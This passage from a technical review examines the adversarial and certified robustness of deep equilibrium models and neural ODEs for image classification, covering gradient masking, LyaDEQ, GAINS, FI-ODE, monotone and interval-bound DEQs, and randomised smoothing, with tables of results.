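| PGD-AT | image updates | 77.51% | 51.62% | 49.31% |
| PGD-AT | random states | 78.93% | 48.18% | 48.09% |
| PGD-AT | both | 80.63% | 49.22% | 43.79% |
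| TRADES | none | 74.92% | 50.46% | 50.33% |
| TRADES | image updates | 73.80% | 51.41% | 50.52% |
| TRADES | random states | 77.64% | 51.10% | 49.64% |
| TRADES | both | 78.89% | 55.18% | 51.50% |

Under AutoAttack, the image updates alone add 1.73 points to PGD-AT and the random states alone add 0.51, but using both loses 3.79. With TRADES, each part alone changes little, and using both adds 1.17 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the TRADES penalty suits their method better. The table gives no spread over repeated training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

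The claim that the DEQ beats conventional networks depends on the last row, where it scores 2.36 points higher than a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES under AutoAttack but 2.58 points lower on clean images.

### Whether the image updates mask gradients

The updates run only during classification, so networks with and without them share the same weights. The updates raise the accuracy of the network trained with TRADES and random states by 4.08 points under PGD but only 1.86 under AutoAttack. For the corresponding PGD-AT network, they raise accuracy by 1.04 points under PGD and lower it by 4.30 under AutoAttack. Some of the apparent benefit therefore comes from the weakness of the PGD attack.

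The attacks have a gap because a gradient from a few unrolled steps leaves out how changing a pixel affects every later image update.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is a common tool for such cases. It runs the real defence in the forward pass and substitutes a simpler function when computing gradients. Yang and colleagues considered it unnecessary because their updates belong only to the forward pass. But the attacker is trying to change that pass's result, so every operation in it matters. Skipping BPDA would be sound if this attack differentiated the updates exactly, but it does not.

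The attack effectively treats each update as a constant added to the image, which is already the simplest form of BPDA. Croce and colleagues warn that this approximation can be weak when a defence takes many steps, and this defence takes up to 40 gradient steps per image.

The transfer tests support this concern. With the updates switched on, the TRADES network had 55.19% accuracy on PGD images made on the same network with random states but no updates, and 55.18% on images made with the updates on. Yang and colleagues take such results as evidence that the strongest attack on each defence is the one made for it, but a difference of 0.01 points means that the attack gained almost nothing from access to the updates.

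Two further attacks, Square and APGD, do not settle the matter. Square left 67.00% accuracy on 1,000 images, so sign 2 is absent. However, the updates make the class scores more confident, and flat scores can hinder Square too. APGD, normally stronger than PGD, left 53.29% when it unrolled five steps from the third state. With four, six or seven steps it left between 56.75% and 57.07%, in all three cases more than ordinary PGD left with the same settings. APGD's result therefore depends heavily on the number of unrolled steps.

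Similar defences have a poor record. Croce and colleagues retested nine defences that optimise during classification, and found that all nine had lower robust accuracy than reported. The most similar is the anti-adversary defence, which alters an image to make the classifier more confident in its current prediction. Its reported robust accuracy was 79.2%, but an attack that used only the predicted label reduced this to 66.6%, the same as the underlying network without the defence.

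The image updates can therefore mask gradients, and the published tests do not rule this out. A label-only attack would be a good first check. An exact gradient attack is also feasible on a lighter version of the defence, which takes one gradient step per round instead of ten. The attacker would have to differentiate through only eight solver iterations and four image updates. This version still had 54.15% accuracy under PGD. It classifies 42.6 images per second, compared with 11.7 for the full defence and 94.9 without updates.

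Until someone runs these attacks, the scores without image updates are safer to rely on. They are 50.33% for TRADES alone and 49.64% with random states, which puts the DEQ roughly level with the ResNet-18.

### Lyapunov-stable DEQs

In *Lyapunov-Stable Deep Equilibrium Models*, Chu, Wei and colleagues (2023) aimed to make a DEQ robust by making its fixed point stable. Their network, LyaDEQ, has a feature extractor, a DEQ, a stability module and an orthogonal layer meant to keep the classes apart. They treat $F(z)=f(z;x)-z$, which is zero at the DEQ's fixed point, as the velocity of a dynamical system.

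The stability module learns a Lyapunov function $V$ and corrects the velocity wherever $V$ would fall too slowly:

$$\hat F(z)=F(z)-\nabla V(z)\,\frac{\max(0,\varphi(z))}{\|\nabla V(z)\|^2},\qquad \varphi(z)=\nabla V(z)^\top F(z)+\alpha V(z)$$

This removes just enough of the velocity to make $V$ fall at a rate of at least $\alpha V$. The function $V$ is a convex neural network plus $\|z\|^2$, shifted so that $V(0)=0$.

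The construction guarantees stability at the origin, not at the DEQ's own fixed points. Because $V$ is zero only at the origin, the corrected system has a single equilibrium there, for every image and every class. For example, with one feature, $V=z^2$ and a DEQ fixed point at $z=2$, the original velocity at that point is zero but the corrected velocity is $-\alpha$, so the state would drift towards 0. Even if the DEQ's fixed points were stable, stability in $z$ would not limit how far they move when an attacker changes the image.

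Chu and colleagues attacked the network with PGD and iterated FGSM (I-FGSM). These are their results on MNIST, along with those for IBP-MonDEQ, a DEQ designed for certified bounds:

| Network | Clean | I-FGSM, 2/255 | I-FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEQ | 96.99% | 50.24% | 49.34% | 45.98% | 45.80% |
| DEQ with orthogonal layer | 96.56% | 29.98% | 29.44% | 29.94% | 29.94% |
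| LyaDEQ without orthogonal layer | 97.10% | 23.18% | 23.25% | 23.17% | 23.26% |
| LyaDEQ | 96.59% | 50.78% | 50.43% | 50.72% | 50.54% |
| IBP-MonDEQ | 99.29% | 96.52% | 96.27% | 94.87% | 94.80% |

LyaDEQ gains about five points over the plain DEQ under PGD and one point or less under I-FGSM. Adding the stability module alone roughly halves the DEQ's accuracy under attack, which contradicts the idea that stability provides the robustness. Chu and colleagues attribute this drop to fixed points of different classes lying too close together. IBP-MonDEQ does far better on MNIST, although Chu and colleagues report that it brings little improvement on some harder image tasks.

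The attack itself looks faulty. Under I-FGSM, the plain DEQ loses 47 points of accuracy at a radius of 2/255, then less than one more point as the radius quadruples to 8/255 (sign 3). The initial drop is also surprisingly large for MNIST, where the undefended neural ODE of Zakwan and colleagues kept 91% accuracy under PGD at a slightly larger radius. Both results could arise if the attack code changed the images by an amount that hardly depended on the stated radius, for instance by clipping rescaled pixels to the wrong range.

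Chu and colleagues also report that LyaDEQ is even more robust when combined with PGD-AT, TRADES or a training set built to contain only features that resist attack. Crediting the stability module with any of that gain would require comparing each combination with a plain DEQ trained in the same way, under attacks that also use the intermediate states.

### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Work on DEQs has since concentrated on speed and convergence. The reversible DEQ of McCallum and colleagues trains stably without a Jacobian penalty. In *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, Sato and Iiduka (2026) seek faster iterations with a convergence guarantee. *Consistency Deep Equilibrium Models* (ICML 2026) trains a network to predict in a few steps another DEQ's final state from any intermediate state.

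There seems to be no published retest of the image updates or of LyaDEQ, and the newest robustness study in Sato and Iiduka's literature review dates from 2024. The new designs would still make better test cases. If convergence were guaranteed, adversarial training could not defeat its own attack by making the solver fail, and with exact gradients a tester would not have to search through 144 approximations.

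## Certified robustness for neural ODEs and equilibrium models

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given radius changes the network's prediction for an image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certificate. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and gradient masking cannot inflate it.

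The contraction bound and Zubov-Net's radius formula could both serve as certificates, but the experiments with those networks included no certified accuracy results. Other researchers have certified the robustness of neural ODEs and DEQs. In the most direct test, no images could be certified for a network trained for stability until its designers also limited its sensitivity to its input.

### Bounding the output of a solver

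The simplest way to certify an ordinary network is interval bound propagation (IBP). It starts with the range of values that an attacker can give each pixel and computes a lower and an upper bound for every feature, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bounds on all other classes' scores, no attack within those ranges can succeed.

These bounds can be very loose for stable dynamics. Suppose Euler's method solves $dz/dt=-z$ in ten steps of 0.1, from a starting state between $-1$ and 1. Each step multiplies the state by 0.9, so the final state lies within 0.35 of zero. Interval arithmetic bounds $z$ and $-0.1z$ separately and adds the results, which ignores that both terms contain the same $z$. Its bound on $|z|$ therefore grows by a factor of 1.1 per step and reaches 2.59 instead of shrinking to 0.35.

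Linear bounds avoid this problem. They limit each feature by linear functions of the previous layer's features, and substituting these functions backwards through the steps recovers the factor of 0.9.

Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* that verifying a neural ODE with a fixed-step solver needs no new theory, because unrolling the solver's steps gives an ordinary feed-forward network. Verification is harder with an adaptive solver because its step lengths vary continuously with the image, so even a tiny range of images can produce infinitely many sequences of steps.

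### GAINS

Zeqiri and colleagues' method, GAINS, replaces the continuous choice of step length with three options. Let $\delta$ be the estimated error divided by the tolerance, $p$ the order of the solver and $\alpha$ a whole number, 2 in the experiments. The solver then updates its step length $h$ by

$$h\leftarrow\begin{cases}\alpha h & \text{if } \delta\le\alpha^{-p}\\ h & \text{if } \alpha^{-p}<\delta\le 1\\ h/\alpha & \text{if } \delta>1\end{cases}$$

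and repeats the step in the last case. With a fifth-order solver, the step length doubles only if the error is at most 1/32 of the tolerance. The first step length is a fixed average from training, so it does not depend on the image either.

The number of possible step sequences is now finite, but it still grows exponentially with the end time. GAINS therefore builds a graph whose nodes are pairs of a time and a step length. For example, a solver at time 0 with a step of 1/2 might accept the step and move to time 1/2, or reject it and retry with a step of 1/4. If the bounds on $\delta$ allow both outcomes, the graph includes both. Paths that reach the same time with the same step length merge, and the node stores one box that encloses all their states. The number of solver steps to analyse then grows only slightly faster than the square of the end time.

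Substituting linear bounds backwards along several paths gives several upper bounds on the same output, such as $u_1$ and $u_2$. GAINS combines them by rewriting their maximum as $u_1+\text{ReLU}(u_2-u_1)$, which it bounds in the same way as a ReLU activation in a network.

The table gives results on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, averaged over three training runs. The radius is the maximum change to each pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and PGD takes 200 steps. The number after each training method is its training radius.

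| Dataset and training | Clean | PGD, 0.1 | Certified, 0.1 | PGD, 0.15 | Certified, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 98.8% | 23.2% | 0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| MNIST, adversarial, 0.11 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 0% | 88.3% | 0% |
| MNIST, GAINS, 0.11 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 84.0% | 47.2% |
| MNIST, GAINS, 0.22 | 91.8% | 88.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 83.7% |
| FashionMNIST, adversarial, 0.11 | 80.9% | 70.2% | 0% | 47.1% | 0% |
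| FashionMNIST, GAINS, 0.11 | 75.1% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 21.1% | 13.3% |

The adversarially trained MNIST network has 95.4% accuracy under attack at radius 0.1, but its certified accuracy is zero. It may well be robust, since a proof can fail just because the bounds are too loose. GAINS training keeps the bounds tight by adding a loss computed from them, but lowers clean accuracy on MNIST by 3 to 7 points. At radius 0.2, the GAINS network trained at 0.22 has 79.7% certified accuracy.

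These results show that certified training works for neural ODEs, but not that neural ODEs are easier to certify than other networks. The main experiments only compare ways of training the same neural ODE.

Certified training reduced performance less on medical time series, which suit neural ODEs because the measurements come at irregular times. The task was to predict a patient's last measurements without the preceding 24 hours of data. Training with GAINS at radius 0.1 raised the mean error from 0.512 to 0.515. With this training, 68.0% of the patients' records were certified to have an error increase of at most 10% plus 0.01 under an attack of that size, compared with none under standard training.

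The GAINS certificate covers the output that the solver computes, including every choice of step length, apart from rounding errors. It doesn't cover the exact trajectory, or the same network run with ordinary Dopri5. Including the step lengths matters in practice because attacks can change them. Zeqiri and colleagues attacked them directly at radius 0.1 and changed the sequence of steps for 98.9% of MNIST images in the network with standard training, and for 65% to 73% in those trained with GAINS. In the SONet study, PGD also changed the solver's steps.

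### FI-ODE

In *FI-ODE*, Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) prove that the state cannot leave the region where the classifier gives the correct label, a property known as forward invariance. They only need to check that the flow points inwards everywhere on the region's boundary, which does not require computing a trajectory with a solver.

The state $\eta$ is a list of class probabilities. It starts with all classes equal, and the image $x$ enters through the velocity $f(\eta,x)$, as in LyaNet. For the correct class $y$, the Lyapunov function is

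$$V_y(\eta)=1-\big(\eta_y-\max_{i\ne y}\eta_i\big)$$

which equals 1 exactly where class $y$ ties with its strongest rival. No image within a Euclidean distance $\bar\epsilon$ of $x$ can push the state out of the correct region if

$$\nabla V_y(\eta)\cdot f(\eta,x)\le-\bar\epsilon\,L_V L_f\qquad\text{for every tied state }\eta$$

Here $L_V=\sqrt2$ is the Lipschitz constant of $V_y$, and $L_f$ is the Lipschitz constant of the velocity with respect to the image. The network uses orthogonal layers, whose weight matrices cannot stretch distances, so $L_f$ is at most 1. For a radius of 36/255, or 0.141, $V_y$ must fall at a rate of at least 0.2. With $L_f$ capped, training cannot reach this rate by making the flow faster and proportionally more sensitive, which LyaNet's bound would allow.

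The proof has to cover infinitely many tied states, so Huang and colleagues check the condition at 41 million grid points and bound how much it can change between them. Bounding this change with Lipschitz constants certified 33.46% of CIFAR-10 images. Using CROWN, a tool that computes linear bounds, raised the figure to 42.27% but increased the time from 2.8 to 240 seconds, apparently per image. With a grid half as fine in each direction, the Lipschitz version certified no images.

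The table compares versions of the network on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255. The attack is AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Lyapunov loss | 69.05% | 56.94% | 16.81% |
| LyaNet's loss, focused sampling, no Lipschitz limit | 82.83% | 74.81% | 0% |
| LyaNet's loss, Lipschitz limit | 73.15% | 64.87% | 41.43% |
| FI-ODE (all three parts) | 78.34% | 67.45% | 42.27% |

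Adding the Lyapunov loss to a network that appears to have the same Lipschitz limit raises certified accuracy by almost 25 points. This is the clearest evidence in this field that training for stability can improve certified robustness. Without the Lipschitz limit, the same kind of training gives the best accuracy under attack but no certificates.

The radius is small, about a twelfth of the largest Euclidean distance that an attack limited to 8/255 per pixel can cover. On MNIST, FI-ODE certified 95.75% of images at a Euclidean radius of 0.1 and 81.65% at 0.2. GAINS certified 89.0% at 0.1 per pixel, which is a stronger result because that limit allows every change of Euclidean size up to 0.1 and some as large as 2.8.

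FI-ODE's certificate covers the exact trajectory, not the solver's output. The velocity must point inwards on the boundary, but it may point outwards just inside it. An exact trajectory turns back before it crosses, but a solver taking a large step can jump over the boundary. A complete certificate for the deployed network would also have to bound the solver's error.

### Monotone equilibrium models

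A certificate for a DEQ has a well-defined output to cover only if there is exactly one fixed point. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, ensured this for layers of the form

$$z^*=\sigma(Wz^*+Ux+b)$$

They require the symmetric part of $I-W$ to have no eigenvalue below a chosen $m>0$. In the terms used for contractive neural ODEs, the logarithmic norm of $W-I$ is at most $-m$. Every such $W$ has the form

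$$W=(1-m)I-A^\top A+B-B^\top$$

so training can adjust $A$ and $B$ freely without ever violating the condition. It guarantees exactly one fixed point for ReLU and many other common activation functions.

The condition allows layers on which plain iteration does not converge. With one feature, $W=-3$, $Ux+b=1$ and a ReLU, the iteration from 0 alternates between 1 and 0, although 0.25 is a fixed point. Winston and Kolter instead use solvers with guaranteed convergence. The simplest mixes the old state with the new input to the activation function. With a mixing weight of 0.2, the example gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching 0.25.

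The same condition limits how far an attack can move the fixed point. Let $\Delta$ be the change in $z^*$ when the image changes by $\delta$. The slope of $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1, so each feature changes in the same direction as its input to $\sigma$, and by no more. Multiplying the two changes and summing over the features gives

$$\|\Delta\|^2\le\Delta^\top(W\Delta+U\delta),\qquad\text{hence}\qquad m\|\Delta\|^2\le\Delta^\top(I-W)\Delta\le\|\Delta\|\,\|U\|\,\|\delta\|$$

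and therefore $\|\Delta\|\le\|U\|\,\|\delta\|/m$. For the layer $0.5z+x$, this gives a factor of 2, which is exact. As with the Jacobian penalty, nothing limits $U$, so a unique fixed point does not by itself make the network robust.

The comparison in *FI-ODE* includes a monotone DEQ certified through its Lipschitz constant. This approach certified 83.09% of MNIST images at radius 0.1 and 50.56% at 0.2, but fewer than 7.37% of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255. A method based on polynomial optimisation, which needs much more computation, certified 99 of 100 MNIST images at 0.1. The Lipschitz bound, rather than the network, therefore probably limited certification on MNIST.

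### Interval bounds for a fixed point

*Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation* (Wei and Kolter, 2022) shows that IBP bounds for a DEQ can settle at finite values, even though IBP gets looser with depth and a DEQ behaves like an infinitely deep network. The paper introduces a monotone layer, IBP-MonDEQ, whose interval bounds are themselves the unique solution of a fixed-point equation. It reports certified robustness comparable to that of ordinary networks of similar size.

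Li, Wang and Lin (2022), in *CerDEQ*, use the same idea with different constraints on the weights. They split $W$ into its positive entries $W^+$ and its negative entries $W^-$ and solve for the upper bound $\bar z$ and the lower bound $\underline z$ together:

$$\bar z=\sigma(W^+\bar z+W^-\underline z+\bar c),\qquad \underline z=\sigma(W^+\underline z+W^-\bar z+\underline c)$$

where $\bar c$ and $\underline c$ bound $Ux+b$ over all allowed images. This pair of equations is a second DEQ, twice as large as the first.

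The second DEQ can diverge even if the first converges. For the matrix with rows $(0.6,-0.6)$ and $(0.6,0.6)$, each iteration shrinks distances by a factor of 0.85, but the interval widths depend on the absolute values of the entries and can grow by a factor of 1.2 per iteration. Li and colleagues prevent this by making $W$ orthogonal and dividing it by $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to each filter.

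This scaling makes the recurrent part of the layer very weak. For a convolution with 64 input channels and 3-by-3 filters, $n$ is 576, and $W$ shrinks any change in the state to at most an eighth of its size. The fixed point is then close to the result of the first two iterations, so infinite depth may contribute little to CerDEQ's advantage.

Li and colleagues compared CerDEQ with three ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All four trained for 70 epochs. The ordinary networks used a fast version of IBP training from 2021, which CerDEQ's training adapts.

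| Network | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | 43.36% | 31.19% |
| WideResNet | 43.26% | 31.21% |
| ResNeXt | 40.67% | 29.38% |
| CerDEQ | 46.57% | 32.79% |

CerDEQ outperforms the seven-layer network, which has the same number of parameters, by 1.6 points in certified accuracy and 3.2 points in clean accuracy. The certified accuracy gain is small but well outside the variation over five runs. Li and colleagues reached 35.28% after 200 epochs, compared with 33.13% for IBP-MonDEQ after 280. They claim a record only among networks with regular convolutional and linear layers.

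No future attack can reduce the 35.28%, but the guarantee comes with lower accuracy. Amini and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 has 84.59% clean accuracy and 49.12% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radius. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, CerDEQ's certified accuracy is 5.55%.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate for any classifier, without analysing its layers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the top class has probability at least $p_A>1/2$ under the noise, the vote cannot change within a Euclidean radius of

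$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The reason is that moving the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$, and this can lower the top class's probability to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|/\sigma)$. At $\|\delta\|=R$ that limit is one half. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.9$, the radius is 0.64.

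Gao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing*, applied this to MDEQ, a DEQ that processes images at several resolutions. They estimated $p_A$ from 10,000 noisy copies, allowing a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. One CIFAR-10 image took 12.89 seconds with 30 solver iterations per copy, and one ImageNet image took 88.33 seconds with 14 iterations of a different solver.

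Gao and colleagues' faster version starts the solver for each noisy copy from the fixed point of an earlier copy. The copies differ only in their noise, so their fixed points are close together and three iterations are nearly enough. But the proof requires independent votes, and these votes are no longer independent. If the solver never moved from its starting point, every vote would repeat the first one. Gao and colleagues therefore rerun a small random sample of the copies from scratch, estimate an upper limit on the share of top-class votes that change, and discard that share before computing the radius. The certificate then applies to the slow, standard version of the network.

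They also smoothed an ordinary ResNet-110 with the same training and evaluation settings. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=0.5$. The column for radius 0 gives the accuracy of the vote on clean images.

| Network | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 65% | 54% | 41% | 23% | 9% | not reported |
| MDEQ, 30 iterations | 67% | 55% | 45% | 23% | 12% | 12.89 s |
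| MDEQ, 1 iteration from zero | 28% | 19% | 13% | 5% | 1% | 1.06 s |
| MDEQ, 3 iterations, reused states | 66% | 54% | 45% | 23% | 11% | 2.55 s |

The DEQ matches the ResNet-110 or beats it by at most four points. The ResNet's results agree with those from the original 2019 smoothing study, so the comparison is with an old baseline rather than the best ordinary network of 2024. On ImageNet, with $\sigma=1$, the smoothed DEQ's certified accuracy is 39% at radius 0.5 and 11% at radius 3.

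Adversarial training improves these certificates as well. For a smaller MDEQ, it raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22% to 30%.

Gao and colleagues also compare their method with Lipschitz bounds, using figures from *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models* by Havens, Araujo and colleagues. LBEN is a DEQ that limits its Lipschitz constant by design, and SLL is a layer structure from ordinary Lipschitz-limited networks. The next table adds the *FI-ODE* results on CIFAR-10 at the same radius, 36/255.

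| Network | Type of certificate | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone DEQ | Lipschitz | 66.66% | below 7.37% |
| LBEN | Lipschitz | 45% | 36% |
| FI-ODE | invariance | 78.34% | 42.27% |
| SLL | Lipschitz | 65% | 56% |
| MDEQ, 3 iterations, reused states | smoothing | 66% | 62% |

Smoothing gives the highest certified accuracy, but its guarantee is probabilistic and requires thousands of solver runs per image. It is also poorly suited to per-pixel limits. Covering every attack within a per-pixel limit of 8/255 requires a certified Euclidean radius of 1.74, and the best smoothed MDEQ certifies only 15% of images even at a radius of 1.5.

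A smoothing certificate holds even if the solver stops far from a fixed point, because the proof treats the network, including its solver, as a black box. Poor convergence can still lower certified accuracy, as in the row with one iteration.

### From the exact fixed point to the computed one

The Lipschitz and interval certificates for DEQs apply to the exact fixed point, which a solver only approximates. For a monotone DEQ, the argument behind the Lipschitz bound also gives a limit on this error. If one more application of the layer changes the solver's state by $r$, the new state lies within $\|W\|\,\|r\|/m$ of the fixed point. With $\|W\|=5$, $m=0.1$ and $\|r\|=0.001$, the error is at most 0.05. A tester can subtract the effect of this error from the margin.

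This only works if the solver runs until $r$ is small enough for every image, including attacked ones. Capping the number of iterations breaks the guarantee, because an attacker could look for images on which the solver converges slowly. A simpler fix for interval bounds is to run both the bounds and the network for exactly $k$ plain iterations from zero. The bounds then enclose the network's state, so no convergence argument is needed. This doesn't apply to CerDEQ, which uses an accelerated solver.

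Two papers from 2026 address numerical error. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) studies monotone DEQs at reduced numerical precision, building on their guaranteed convergence. Borisevich (2026), in *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks*, covers more general DEQs, which may have several fixed points. The method starts from a known fixed point, changes the input gradually and certifies that the solver, rounding included, stays on the same branch of solutions. If it cannot prove this within its computing budget, it returns an inconclusive result. The guarantee covers only the solver's accuracy, so certifying robustness would still require a bound on how far an attack can move the fixed point.
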